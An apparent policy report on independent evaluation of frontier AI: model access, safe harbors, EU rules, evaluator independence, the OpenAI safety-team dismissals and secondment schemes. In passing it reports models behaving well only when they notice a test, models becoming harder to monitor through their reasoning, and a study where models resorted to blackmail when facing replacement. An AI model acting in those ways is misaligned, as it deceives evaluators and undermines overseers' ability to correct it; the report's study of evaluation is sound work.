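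The two positions are compatible, because the access an evaluator needs depends on the claim. An evaluator who sees a model break into a test network can report that capability without having the model's weights. Casper and colleagues' argument is much stronger when a company claims that its model is safe, and it has become stronger since 2024 as models have got better at recognising tests. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, asking it more questions may not reveal how it behaves otherwise. Charnock and colleagues mention that Apollo Research had this worry about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests.

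### Security and trade secrets

Companies have good reasons to be careful about deeper access. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a real cyberattack. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to a model's internal activity could approximate its weights fairly easily. An interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers doesn't fully protect them unless it also restricts what researchers can extract.

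Even black-box access can give away trade secrets, because a competitor can train a cheaper model on a better model's answers, known as distillation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies have begun sharing information to detect it. Such detection could cause trouble for honest evaluators, because a research project that sends 100,000 systematic questions to a model may look much like an attempt to copy it.

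Casper and colleagues answer the security objection with practices from other fields. Auditors could write their tests on a mock version of the model and submit them for the company to run on the real one. They could also work in a secure room at the company's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's 300 or so inspectors visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality contracts would cover what they remember, as they do for financial auditors. Casper and colleagues also point out that employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, because AI companies constantly recruit each other's researchers. The same goes for professors on leave. A company that employs a professor for two years, knowing they may return to campus, has already accepted much of this risk.

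With these precautions, the objection is a weak reason to refuse all deeper access. *Developing a framework for secure third-party access to frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation. But the precautions require money and staff time from both sides. A specialist auditing firm can spread the cost of secure computers and staff vetting over many contracts, whereas a professor with two doctoral students probably can't.

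### Banned tests, changing models and unreleased ones

Terms of service can also restrict evaluators who already have access to a model. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of several leading companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, prohibited much of the research that had exposed flaws in their models. The companies wrote these terms to stop criminals, but the terms make no clear exception for honest testers.

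Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. In one case, an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator had what the artist's article called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning, and the artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. For an academic, losing the account can be worse than losing the money, because other projects may depend on the account.

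It is hard to say how much research these rules prevent. Longpre and colleagues relied on informal discussions with people who had gone ahead with their tests, which they acknowledge leaves out everyone who was too worried to start.

A developer can also change or withdraw a model while researchers are studying it. If a team runs the same test in January and March and gets different results, it needs to know whether the model has changed or the first result was a fluke. Bucknall and Trager therefore recommend that companies keep old versions available to researchers. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may also change so much in its last few weeks of development that a pre-release evaluation tests something different from what the company sells.

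Most outsiders can't test a model while the company is using it only internally. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post, calls the difference between what employees and outsiders can use the "model access gap" and warns that it may grow. Public testing will catch a flaw that mainly harms customers, though a little late. It helps much less if the harm comes from the company's own use of the model, for example to write the software its security depends on.

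The few evaluators who get early access may have very little time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues, who think evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

Open-weight models avoid most of these problems. Once a researcher has downloaded a model, the developer cannot suspend access to that copy or change it, and the researcher can retrain it and study its internals without asking permission. Longpre and colleagues found that much of the independent testing they knew of used Meta's Llama models for this reason.

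Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. This gap hardly matters for studying how language models in general store facts or respond to flattery.

The gap between open-weight and closed models matters more for dangerous abilities. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, so open-weight models were then about as good at hacking as the closed models of March or April. Since April, closed models have gone from completing one of the UK AI Security Institute's easier test networks to completing the hardest. Anyone who judged AI hacking ability from open-weight models alone would miss that progress.

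Both gaps also measure only performance. Kimi may score as well as a Claude model from three months earlier and still respond quite differently to a request for help with a crime. Evaluators also can't determine whether the filters around ChatGPT work by running tests on Kimi.

A company can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards to it, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. If outsiders can properly study a dangerous ability only once it appears in an open-weight model, they will understand it too late for anyone to withdraw the model. Early access to closed models would give them a few months' warning.

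### Structured access

Structured access is a way of giving approved outsiders more than the public gets without handing over the weights. Bucknall and Trager worked out what it would require for AI research by reviewing published papers and interviewing researchers. Combined with the security measures that Charnock and colleagues suggest, a scheme would work roughly like this:

1. A researcher applies, describing the project and the access it needs. The company grants only the minimum that the project requires.
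2. A board that is independent of the company's own research weighs the project's benefits against its risks. Many researchers get shallow access, and a smaller group whom the company trusts more, perhaps under confidentiality agreements, gets deeper access.
3. The researcher works through a special research API while the weights stay on the company's servers. The API reveals token probabilities, allows retraining and keeps old versions available. It also offers families of models that differ in one respect, such as size.
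4. The company logs what the researcher does, and the account expires at the end of the project.
5. The researcher publishes the results but leaves out confidential details about the model.

The families of models in step 3 would be particularly useful. For example, a researcher could compare the versions from before and after a stage of safety training to find out whether that stage made the model more evasive, instead of having to guess from the finished model alone.

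Bucknall and Trager left inspection of internal activity out of their recommended API because it was too sensitive and the methods for using it were immature. The API would therefore support retraining tests but not the classifier that Casper and colleagues describe.

Logging and publication rules protect the company but disadvantage the evaluator. A company that records every question can prepare its next model for the same test. A published paper may be unconvincing if it must leave out confidential details that explain the result.

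Companies can also abuse their power to choose which researchers get access. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped people get into its programmes. They suggest that companies let universities, non-profits or the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) make this choice instead. Meta had already tried something similar with its social media data, using the University of Michigan as the intermediary.

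Researchers can already study the internals of large open-weight models through the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which keeps the models running on shared chips with support from the US National Science Foundation. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) describes how a researcher writes a short program that specifies which internal values to record or change. NDIF's servers run the program on their copy of the model and send back the results. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* advertises models as large as the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1. At two bytes per weight, that model needs two eight-chip servers, which would cost a university about $35,000 a month to rent.

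Bau Lab's *NDIF resilient ecosystem* presents NDIF as a middle way between publishing a model and keeping it closed. The service shows that researchers can study a very large model's internals remotely. But anyone can download the Llama model it hosts, so NDIF hasn't had to stop users from reconstructing the weights, which would be the main worry for a company with a closed model.

The companies' own programmes offer much less depth.

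| Scheme | What researchers get | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| NDIF | Internal activity of large open-weight models | No closed models |
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 of API credits, valid for a year | Public models only |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Free API credits for safety research | No unreleased or experimental models |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Stipend, computing, API credits and mentoring | No access to internal systems |

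According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, the company offers $1,000 in credits, reviews applications once a quarter and issues the credits four to six weeks later. The credits would pay for about six attempts at the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, far too few to show that a model almost never succeeds. An applicant who just misses a review could wait more than four months, and by then an open-weight model may have caught up with the one they wanted to test.

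The Anthropic entry reflects the programme's terms in May 2025, when Anthropic said it couldn't extend access to non-public models because of the number of applicants. OpenAI (2026) announced its fellowship in April. It runs from September 2026 to February 2027, and safety evaluation is among its priorities. The fellowship is more generous than the credits, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* reports that fellows can't use OpenAI's internal systems. All three company programmes help researchers who are short of money, but none gives them access to the internal activity of a closed model.

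### Safe harbor

A safe harbor would make it safer for researchers to use the access they already have, but it would not give them more. Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two promises. The legal promise is not to sue anyone who tests a system in good faith and follows published rules, such as reporting flaws promptly and leaving other people's data alone. In the United States, this would mainly remove the threat of civil claims under laws against hacking and against bypassing copyright protection. The technical promise is to make every reasonable effort not to penalise researchers' accounts, and to restore any that the company suspends by mistake.

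Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals would gain nothing by posing as researchers, because the legal promise protects only people who can show afterwards that they followed the rules. This works for lawsuits, which happen after the event, but less well for blocking accounts, because a company has to decide within minutes whether to block someone who seems to be planning an attack. For accounts, Longpre and colleagues propose that trusted institutions approve researchers in advance, or that companies offer a transparent appeal.

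A company's promise not to sue can't protect a researcher from criminal prosecution, for instance for generating images that are illegal to create. It also offers little protection if the company alone decides who acted in good faith, a right that Anthropic and Meta both reserved in 2024.

A later paper by Longpre and a larger group, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), deals with what happens after someone finds a flaw. It proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports on all kinds of flaws and include a safe harbor, and a shared system for passing reports on to everyone affected. The shared system matters because the same trick often works on several companies' models, so a researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed.

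AI developers have only partly adopted safe harbors for outside research. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal, though Longpre and colleagues thought the wording left its scope somewhat unclear. Anthropic and Meta protected only traditional security research at the time. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. According to OpenAI's current FAQ, researchers are still bound by its usage policy and can appeal suspensions they think were mistaken.

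In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with security testers, published a standard safe harbor for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Its chief legal and policy officer told CyberScoop that the standard builds on a US Justice Department policy of not prosecuting good-faith security researchers. The standard protects researchers only from companies that adopt it.

### What the European Union requires

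The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice or by using other suitable methods, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that have signed the code, and xAI has signed its safety chapter, according to European Commission statements quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering.

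Signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must have independent outsiders evaluate their models. Kris Yotam's wiki page on the code lists two exemptions, one for a model similarly safe to one that already complies and one for a company that can't find a qualified evaluator. Charnock and colleagues report that the code treats 20 working days as enough time for most evaluations, at least four times what the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. But the code requires only "appropriate" access, and they think this could mean anything from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information, depending on which of the code's standards applies.

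For models already on sale, the code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires signatories to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version, its chain of thought where one exists, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing these evaluators and may not train on the test questions or answers without permission.

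The chapter also includes something close to both promises that Longpre and colleagues asked for, since signatories agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow the rules. Signatories may normally delay publication of a finding for no more than 30 working days (about six weeks), whereas Longpre and colleagues would have accepted the 90 days usual in security research. But this protection is for independent external evaluators, whom the company can select, while Longpre and colleagues wanted to protect anyone who behaved responsibly. The chapter also doesn't specify how many evaluators are adequate. Because these duties apply to versions on the market, they don't give evaluators access to models that a company uses only internally.

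The European Commission can demand far more access for itself. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and the rules for using them took effect eight days later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission require a company to provide the weights, the source code and every level of access that employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging so the company can't watch the test.

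The Commission may appoint independent experts, including academics, to carry out these evaluations. It must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, so a professor who has just returned from leave at a frontier company might not qualify. The experts must also keep business secrets and other sensitive information confidential. A university researcher working for the Commission could see more of a frontier model than any of the companies' research programmes would allow, but might be unable to publish much of what they found.

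## What makes an evaluator independent

Hardly anyone who tests closed models is completely independent of the companies that make them, because a company can usually stop cooperating with an evaluator whose findings it dislikes. Evaluators' other ties vary much more. Some own shares in the company or receive free computing from it, some hope for a job there, and some need its permission to publish.

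### Six tests

People often call an evaluator independent if the company doesn't employ them. Six questions give a fuller picture:

1. Who employs the evaluator?
2. Who pays for the work, whether in money, shares or free use of the model?
3. Who chooses the questions and methods?
4. Who can end the evaluator's access to the model?
5. Who can block or delay publication?
6. Where does the evaluator hope to work next?

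An evaluation isn't independent if the developer employs the evaluators, chooses their questions or can block their report. Payment, access and job prospects can reduce independence to varying degrees without ruling it out. They give evaluators a reason to be lenient with the company, but a determined evaluator can ignore it.

An evaluator's independence depends partly on who chooses the questions, which is easy to overlook. A company could hire an outside laboratory to test whether its model gives dangerous advice on chemistry, where its safeguards are strong, but not on hacking, where they are weak. The laboratory's report could be accurate and still give readers too favourable an impression. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to define their own measures instead of confirming the ones a company has selected. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't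 shop around for a favourable auditor. Otherwise lenient auditors may win the most work even if no company asks for leniency. Several members of the group work for METR and Apollo Research, which could gain business if companies adopted these proposals, so readers should also ask how independent the group is.

### Five kinds of evaluator

The table applies the tests to five cases.

| The developer… | Professor on leave at the company | University lab with donated credits | Non-profit with free model access | Government institute | Company safety team |
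|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| employs the evaluator | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| pays for the work | Yes, partly in shares | Partly, in credits | Partly, in free use | Usually not | Yes |
| chooses the questions | Yes | Only by selecting projects | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| can end access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| can block publication | Yes | Rarely | Depends on the contract | Depends on the agreement | Yes |
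| may be the next employer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Already is |

All five can lose their access. Only the European Commission and people who study open-weight models are safe from that.

A professor on industrial leave works for the company until the leave ends. Back on campus, the professor can again choose questions and publish freely, but may still own company shares. Suppose, for illustration, that the shares are worth $2 million and a damaging test result would lower their price by 5%. The professor would lose $100,000 by publishing it, more than many academics earn in a year. The professor could remove this conflict of interest by selling the shares first. Disclosing them would only warn readers about it.

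A university laboratory that loses its donated credits can buy the same access with grant money, as long as the company still accepts it as a customer. Its members' career plans may affect its independence more than the credits do. Stephen Casper, who led the 2024 paper on black-box audits and now teaches at Harvard, said that most people on his old floor at MIT had some idea of "a future in which they work for Anthropic". *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that Casper thinks such hopes can narrow people's research and policy recommendations. In May, Casper publicly ruled out ever working for a large technology company, but he would still accept an AI company's money if it came through a third party.

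METR, the non-profit that investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, has been unusually careful about its funding. According to METR, it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use a significant number of free tokens from the companies. Donors could perhaps pay for those, but they can't buy access to an unreleased model. METR explained in an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that several companies had given it non-public access and computing credits without formally committing to continue.

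Access also restricts what METR's staff can say. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that staff refer to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda" and may use only public information when commenting on a developer. They may say that METR found one company's model better than another's. Outside official communications, they should avoid saying that no company has anything close to a given capability, presumably because listeners could infer what METR had seen. Even confirming that METR lacks access to a model counts as a slip. An evaluator who knows more about a model may therefore be less free to discuss it than a professor who has used only the public version.

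A government institute doesn't need companies' money, but it answers to politicians. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of political as well as commercial influence. Where testing is voluntary, the institute also has to keep companies willing to take part. The UK AI Security Institute helps fund METR, so when the two agree about a model, that is slightly weaker evidence than if they were unconnected.

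### Whether company money changes findings

The best-known study of company funding in AI is Abdalla and Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), which compares the technology industry's support for academics with the tobacco industry's. They examined the funding of computer science professors at MIT, Toronto, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 professors whose funding sources they could identify, 77 (52%) had received money directly from large technology companies. Those 77 were 29% of the whole sample, so the true share could be between 29% and about 73%, depending on how many of the remaining professors had also received such money. Among professors working on AI ethics, 58% had company funding.

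These figures show that the ties are common, but not that they change anyone's findings. A professor may have criticised Google just as harshly after receiving its money as before. Companies may also give grants to the most productive researchers, who would have been influential anyway.

*Big Tech Companies Impact on Research* (2022) describes how funding could change research without any company intending it. Academics may propose projects that they think a company will like, and those who work on many company-funded projects may gradually develop an "industrial viewpoint". The first effect could mean that nobody runs an evaluation that a company would find awkward, and a comparison of published results would not reveal the omission.

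Medicine has much stronger evidence, because researchers there have compared large numbers of studies with and without company sponsorship. In 2017, Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers that made such comparisons for drugs and medical devices, working for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If 50 out of 100 studies without company sponsorship reported favourable results, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

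The sponsored studies were at least as well conducted as the others by the usual measures, so a reader checking their methods might not have noticed a problem. The likely causes include the choice of comparison treatment and the choice of which results to publish.

The medical evidence applies best to AI when a developer chooses the tests and can withhold the report, since a drug company can do much the same. It applies less well when a developer gives researchers free credits. If a professor using donated credits reports that a publicly available model is safe, a sceptic can often run the same questions for a few hundred dollars, whereas repeating a drug trial may take years. But outsiders can't repeat a test of an unreleased model without the developer's help.

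An AI company's preferred result also isn't always obvious. A high score on a hacking test may alarm regulators and impress customers, so a bias towards the company's interests could push the score in either direction. The medical figures are a good reason to expect company ties to affect AI evaluations, but we can't use them to estimate the size of the effect.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund instead of paying their own assessors. It argues that philanthropic money is too unpredictable to support enough assessments. With a common fund, assessors would have less to fear from displeasing any one company. A finding that embarrassed the whole industry could still be awkward, particularly since the plan relies on the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to bring the founding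 members together and provide the first money. The fund would be more convincing if outsiders chose the assessors.

### The economists who joined AI companies

Between May and July 2026, Google hired Alexander Imas of the University of Chicago, and Anthropic hired Chad Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia. The three economists, all on leave, study how AI will affect jobs. Although model testing is not their profession, governments use research like theirs for a similar purpose, to judge how a company's products will affect the public.

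Tiku says AI companies attract researchers with data that outsiders want, immense computing resources, better pay, possibly shares, and the chance to work on what the companies present as the world's most urgent problem. Jack Clark, who runs Anthropic's internal think tank, says its research produces better data for the world even when the findings reflect badly on AI. Molly Kinder, who heads an organisation studying AI and workers, expects the new recruits to press their employers to release more data. But she also thinks the public will lose out if the recruits can't speak freely, because few experts both understand the technology and have people's trust.

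Data on how people use ChatGPT may be less useful than they sound. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time and left in May, said that these records don't reveal whether an AI agent is about to replace a worker. Watching a company redesign its workflow would reveal that, and a university economist could do so without an AI company's permission.

The most direct evidence of interference comes from Brad Carson, who chairs a political fundraising group backed by Anthropic. He said that academics who had moved to technology companies had sent him policy papers that their new employers wouldn't let them publish. He didn't name the companies, so readers can't check the story or tell how often this happens.

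All three economists had already published work on the possible economic benefits of advanced AI, so if their next papers are optimistic, that won't show that an employer changed their minds. A company can influence a debate without changing anyone's mind, by hiring people whose work it likes and giving them more data and computing power than their critics have.

Jones also joined a Federal Reserve task force on AI in July. Anthropic said he serves as an independent expert. His advice may be excellent, but an Anthropic employee isn't independent on any question that affects Anthropic's business.

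### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees raised a separate question about how freely a company's staff can talk to an outside evaluator. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation for OpenAI. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

The Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). On 9 October, OpenAI said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute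 over AI risks*, 2026). The company also alleged a pattern of misconduct, but didn't give specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

The three deny wrongdoing. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.

Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three say that the executive had given her access for recruiting and that the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked. They say she then opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI models can still be monitored. According to the letter, he kept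 his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

The two sides disagree most directly about whether OpenAI's rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, while Korbak and colleagues write that the company was still developing its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation. Both could be partly right if OpenAI had clear general rules on confidential information but none yet on what to tell an outside investigator. OpenAI hasn't published the evidence from its own investigation, so outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair.

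METR had published its report in late August, so the dismissals couldn't have blocked it, but they could make the next investigation harder. An outside investigator needs employees to explain which records to ask for and what they mean. Employees who don't know what they are allowed to say will probably say less, and this could happen even if OpenAI had good reason to dismiss all three.

A company needs to be able to punish leaks, and METR's own confidentiality rules show that evaluators accept the need for secrecy. Clear written rules for staff would help both sides. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to provide them. They also ask it to keep the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

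### What insiders do better

At OpenAI, Korbak helped investigate why the company's Astra models had become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. An outside tester might have noticed the change, but finding its cause would probably have required training records and experiments on unreleased versions.

Insiders can get faults fixed before release, and they also have more help from AI agents. Chandar and Frazier write that agents at OpenAI do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour.

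An employee may be more candid than an outsider. An employee can write in an internal memo that a safeguard doesn't work without worrying about headlines, while an outside group that wants to test the next model has a reason to soften its criticism. This is a fair point about METR and government institutes, but it applies much less to a professor who tests the public version and has no special access to lose.

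But only the people who read the memo benefit from its candour, and the employee has more to lose than an outsider. Korbak and colleagues write that they could disagree openly at OpenAI until their dismissal. If they are right that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak, a company can lose that candour in a few days.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) recommends outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the developer. This arrangement is sensible for finding and fixing faults, but less suitable for earning the public's trust.

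### Independence and competence

The six tests measure an evaluator's independence, not competence. A retired teacher with no ties to the industry could ask a chatbot ten questions about poisons, get ten refusals and wrongly conclude that it is safe. A company's safety team could run an excellent evaluation of the same chatbot without being independent. To judge competence, readers need other evidence, such as published methods or earlier results that someone else has reproduced.

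Strict rules on independence can also make competent evaluators harder to find. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, a post about METR's funding, Barnes writes that developers' arguments that their models are safe increasingly depend on details of how the models were trained. METR therefore has to hire people who might otherwise work for the developers, and compete with those companies on pay.

Many of these people move between AI companies and the organizations that evaluate them. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak worked at Anthropic and Balesni helped found Apollo Research. Wang interned at OpenAI in 2019, led a team at the UK AI Security Institute and returned to OpenAI in 2025. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. A long cooling-off period would discourage evaluators from going easy on a future employer, but it would also keep people out of evaluation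 while their knowledge of the companies was most up to date.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors subcontract work or form consortia when they lack some of the necessary expertise. A university team with no company ties could choose the questions, write the report, and bring in former company researchers, with their ties disclosed, for the parts that need inside knowledge.

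## Secondments, joint posts and pay

A secondment is a temporary posting to another organisation with a right to return. An institute that borrowed an engineer from an AI company could gain inside knowledge without permanently matching the company's pay. A professor who spent two years at a government institute could test models that universities can't access. In practice, schemes run by companies tend to pay outsiders the most, and the large new American scheme for lending company engineers to the government mostly assigns them to work other than testing models.

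### From universities to companies

When professors take industrial leave, the company pays them, normally owns what they produce and decides what they can publish. In *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025), New York University professor Anasse Bari blames what he sees as a decline in joint university–company posts on companies' offers of millions of dollars for full-time work. If he is right, universities can't revive joint posts on their own, because companies no longer want to share a professor's time. The two employers in a joint post also need to agree in advance who owns a new safety test, since the university may want to publish a test that the company wants to keep private.

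Companies also offer short fellowships. More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's since early 2025. Fellows spend four months on a safety project, chosen from ideas that Anthropic's researchers pitch. They receive $3,850 a week, or £2,310 in Britain, according to the University of Chicago, and about $15,000 a month for computing. Over a full year, the stipend would come to about $200,000, compared with the $155,000 that Sternlicht gives as the average professor's salary, and fellows don't need a PhD.

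The programme aims to produce public results, and over 65% of fellows have published work from it. Some of that work is evaluation, including a project in which fellows put 16 frontier models in simulated companies. Models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour such as blackmail when they faced replacement. Anthropic pays for the work and proposes the questions, so the evaluation isn't independent, but other researchers can read and criticise it.

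Fellows mostly use open models and public interfaces. This makes it easier for them to publish, because they see little confidential material, but they also learn less about unreleased systems than an employee would.

Over 35% of past fellows in Anthropic's fellowship went on to work for the company full-time. Anthropic says it has supported many more to do safety work at other organisations, so the fellowship both trains outside researchers and recruits some of them.

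### From companies to government

The US government's personnel office, OPM, launched Tech Force in December 2025 to recruit 1,000 engineers and other specialists. Axios' *Trump turns to Big Tech for AI government workforce* (2025) explains that technology companies can lend staff to the program for two years, at government salaries of $135,000 to $195,000. These staff take leave from their companies, keep their company stock and then return. People from outside the companies can also apply. OPM lists OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its partners.

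Members become federal employees, so the agency that hires them pays them and assigns their work. Under US law, nobody holds copyright in what federal employees write as part of their jobs, though an agency can still keep a report confidential.

Tech Force had about 500 engineers in November 2026, half its initial goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Money may be part of the reason. LawAI's *US Tech Force* warned that agencies would have to pay the salaries from their existing budgets. In an older fellowship programme, half the finalists never got a federal post, and an $8,000 fee for each hire seems to have discouraged agencies from hiring.

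Even 500 engineers is twice as many as the previous administration's AI hiring drive recruited in a year, but few are likely to test frontier models. LawAI found that the scheme's listed projects mainly involved modernising government computer systems and did not mention evaluation. It recommends adding evaluation, partly because the work might attract good applicants. It also suggests sending civil servants to companies for a year or two, which would teach them how developers work but also expose them to recruiters.

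Fortune (2026) reports that the partner companies have agreed to consider Tech Force members for jobs afterwards. The government could compete for the same people. A House bill would give them a faster route to permanent federal posts (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). LawAI proposes that, for three years after they finish, members could apply for such posts without competing against the general public, so that someone could try a company job and still come back easily.

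### From universities to government

American universities and non-profits can lend staff to federal agencies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. These staff keep their original jobs and can keep their salaries, even if those are much higher than government pay. For most purposes, including ethics rules, they count as federal employees. *Governing by Assignment* (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024) found that people on these postings made up 12.3% of the National Science Foundation's staff in 2022 and about half of the staff of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

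The arrangement could suit evaluation. A professor could test models for the government for a year or two, then return to the same laboratory and students. But an outside body often pays the salary, and that has caused trouble. In December 2022, Politico reported that Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, was helping to fund dozens of jobs in the Biden administration, and a senator began reviewing the practice a few weeks later. Cui and colleagues think the risk is higher for people who award grants than for those doing basic research. An evaluator whose report could delay a product launch seems closer to those who award grants.

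NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions ordinary federal hiring and guest researcher arrangements as ways to work at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST, the centre's parent agency, also takes researchers through universities, but only those that hold an award under its programme, according to Morgan State University's *AI Dataset Documentation Researcher*. Another Morgan State advert offers a one-year, full-time post at NIST, which can be extended only if funding is available.

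The UK AI Security Institute mostly hires people directly. One advert from its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, offers a research scientist £85,000 and a pension contribution of £24,624. Another advert, Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, asks for at least four days a week for at least 24 months, which would leave a professor at most one day a week for the university. The institute's careers page promises opportunities to publish and says benefits may differ for people on secondment.

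Secondment to the institute has been narrower. A 2024 advert, copied on Jobijoba, was open to civil servants on loan and to staff of certain public bodies on secondment. Applicants needed their employer's agreement first, so a short-staffed department could have stopped someone from applying.

Another British scheme, described in C2D3's *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025*, seconds people into the same ministry and reimburses their home employer for actual salary costs up to £85,000 a year. Fellows need a contract with that employer that outlasts the fellowship. This guarantees them a job to return to, but it would exclude a postdoc whose contract was about to end, and postdocs are the academics most likely to have time for a posting. The fellowships are also meant for people who have built products, so the scheme is a model for evaluation secondments but does not itself provide them.

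| Scheme | Who pays | Length | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic fellowship | Anthropic | 4 months | Over 35% join Anthropic |
| Tech Force | The federal agency | Up to 2 years | Company staff can return to their employer |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The agency, the home institution or both | Temporary | Home post stays open |
| UK open-source fellowship | Home employer, with up to £85,000 a year reimbursed | Fixed term | Home contract continues |

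People with a right to return don't have to use it, and there is little evidence on how many do. About 70% of academics who moved to industry before 2021 stayed there for five years, but many of them had no post to return to. Tech Force is too new for its first members to have finished their two-year terms.

### What higher pay could achieve

Sanders and Schneier argue that universities should raise doctoral stipends and postdoc salaries and limit the growth of pay for high-profile professors, rather than try to outbid companies for stars. They reason that research is teamwork, and cite a study of papers from 1900 to 2011 in which larger collaborations consistently had more impact, even after accounting for self-citation.

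The $1.5 million needed to close the gap in top pay for one researcher could instead raise 75 doctoral stipends from about $40,000, the figure Sternlicht gives, to $60,000. Spending it on stipends would also direct the money to the group most likely to leave, since researchers under 40 leave universities at about six times the rate of older ones.

Higher stipends wouldn't keep everyone. Sternlicht describes a University of Chicago student with no professional experience who left a doctorate for a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. An extra $20,000 would hardly have mattered. A cap on senior pay could also drive out the professors who would have supervised the better-paid students.

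Universities can also offer the freedom to publish. Sanders and Schneier cite evidence that company research jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries about 20% lower than similar jobs that forbid it. Men in industry averaged $158,000 between 2011 and 2021, while university pay averaged $93,000. If academics would accept the same 20% discount, the freedom to publish would make up for about $32,000 of that $65,000 gap, or about half. At the top, where industry pays $1.94 million, it would make up for $388,000, only a quarter of the gap.

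A university or government institute could therefore plausibly compete for ordinary researchers by offering somewhat higher pay along with the freedom to publish. Closing the average gap of $65,000 for 100 evaluators would cost $6.5 million a year, slightly less than the cost of the National AI Research Resource's operations centre. Competing for the best-paid 100 would cost over $150 million, and companies could respond by raising their offers.

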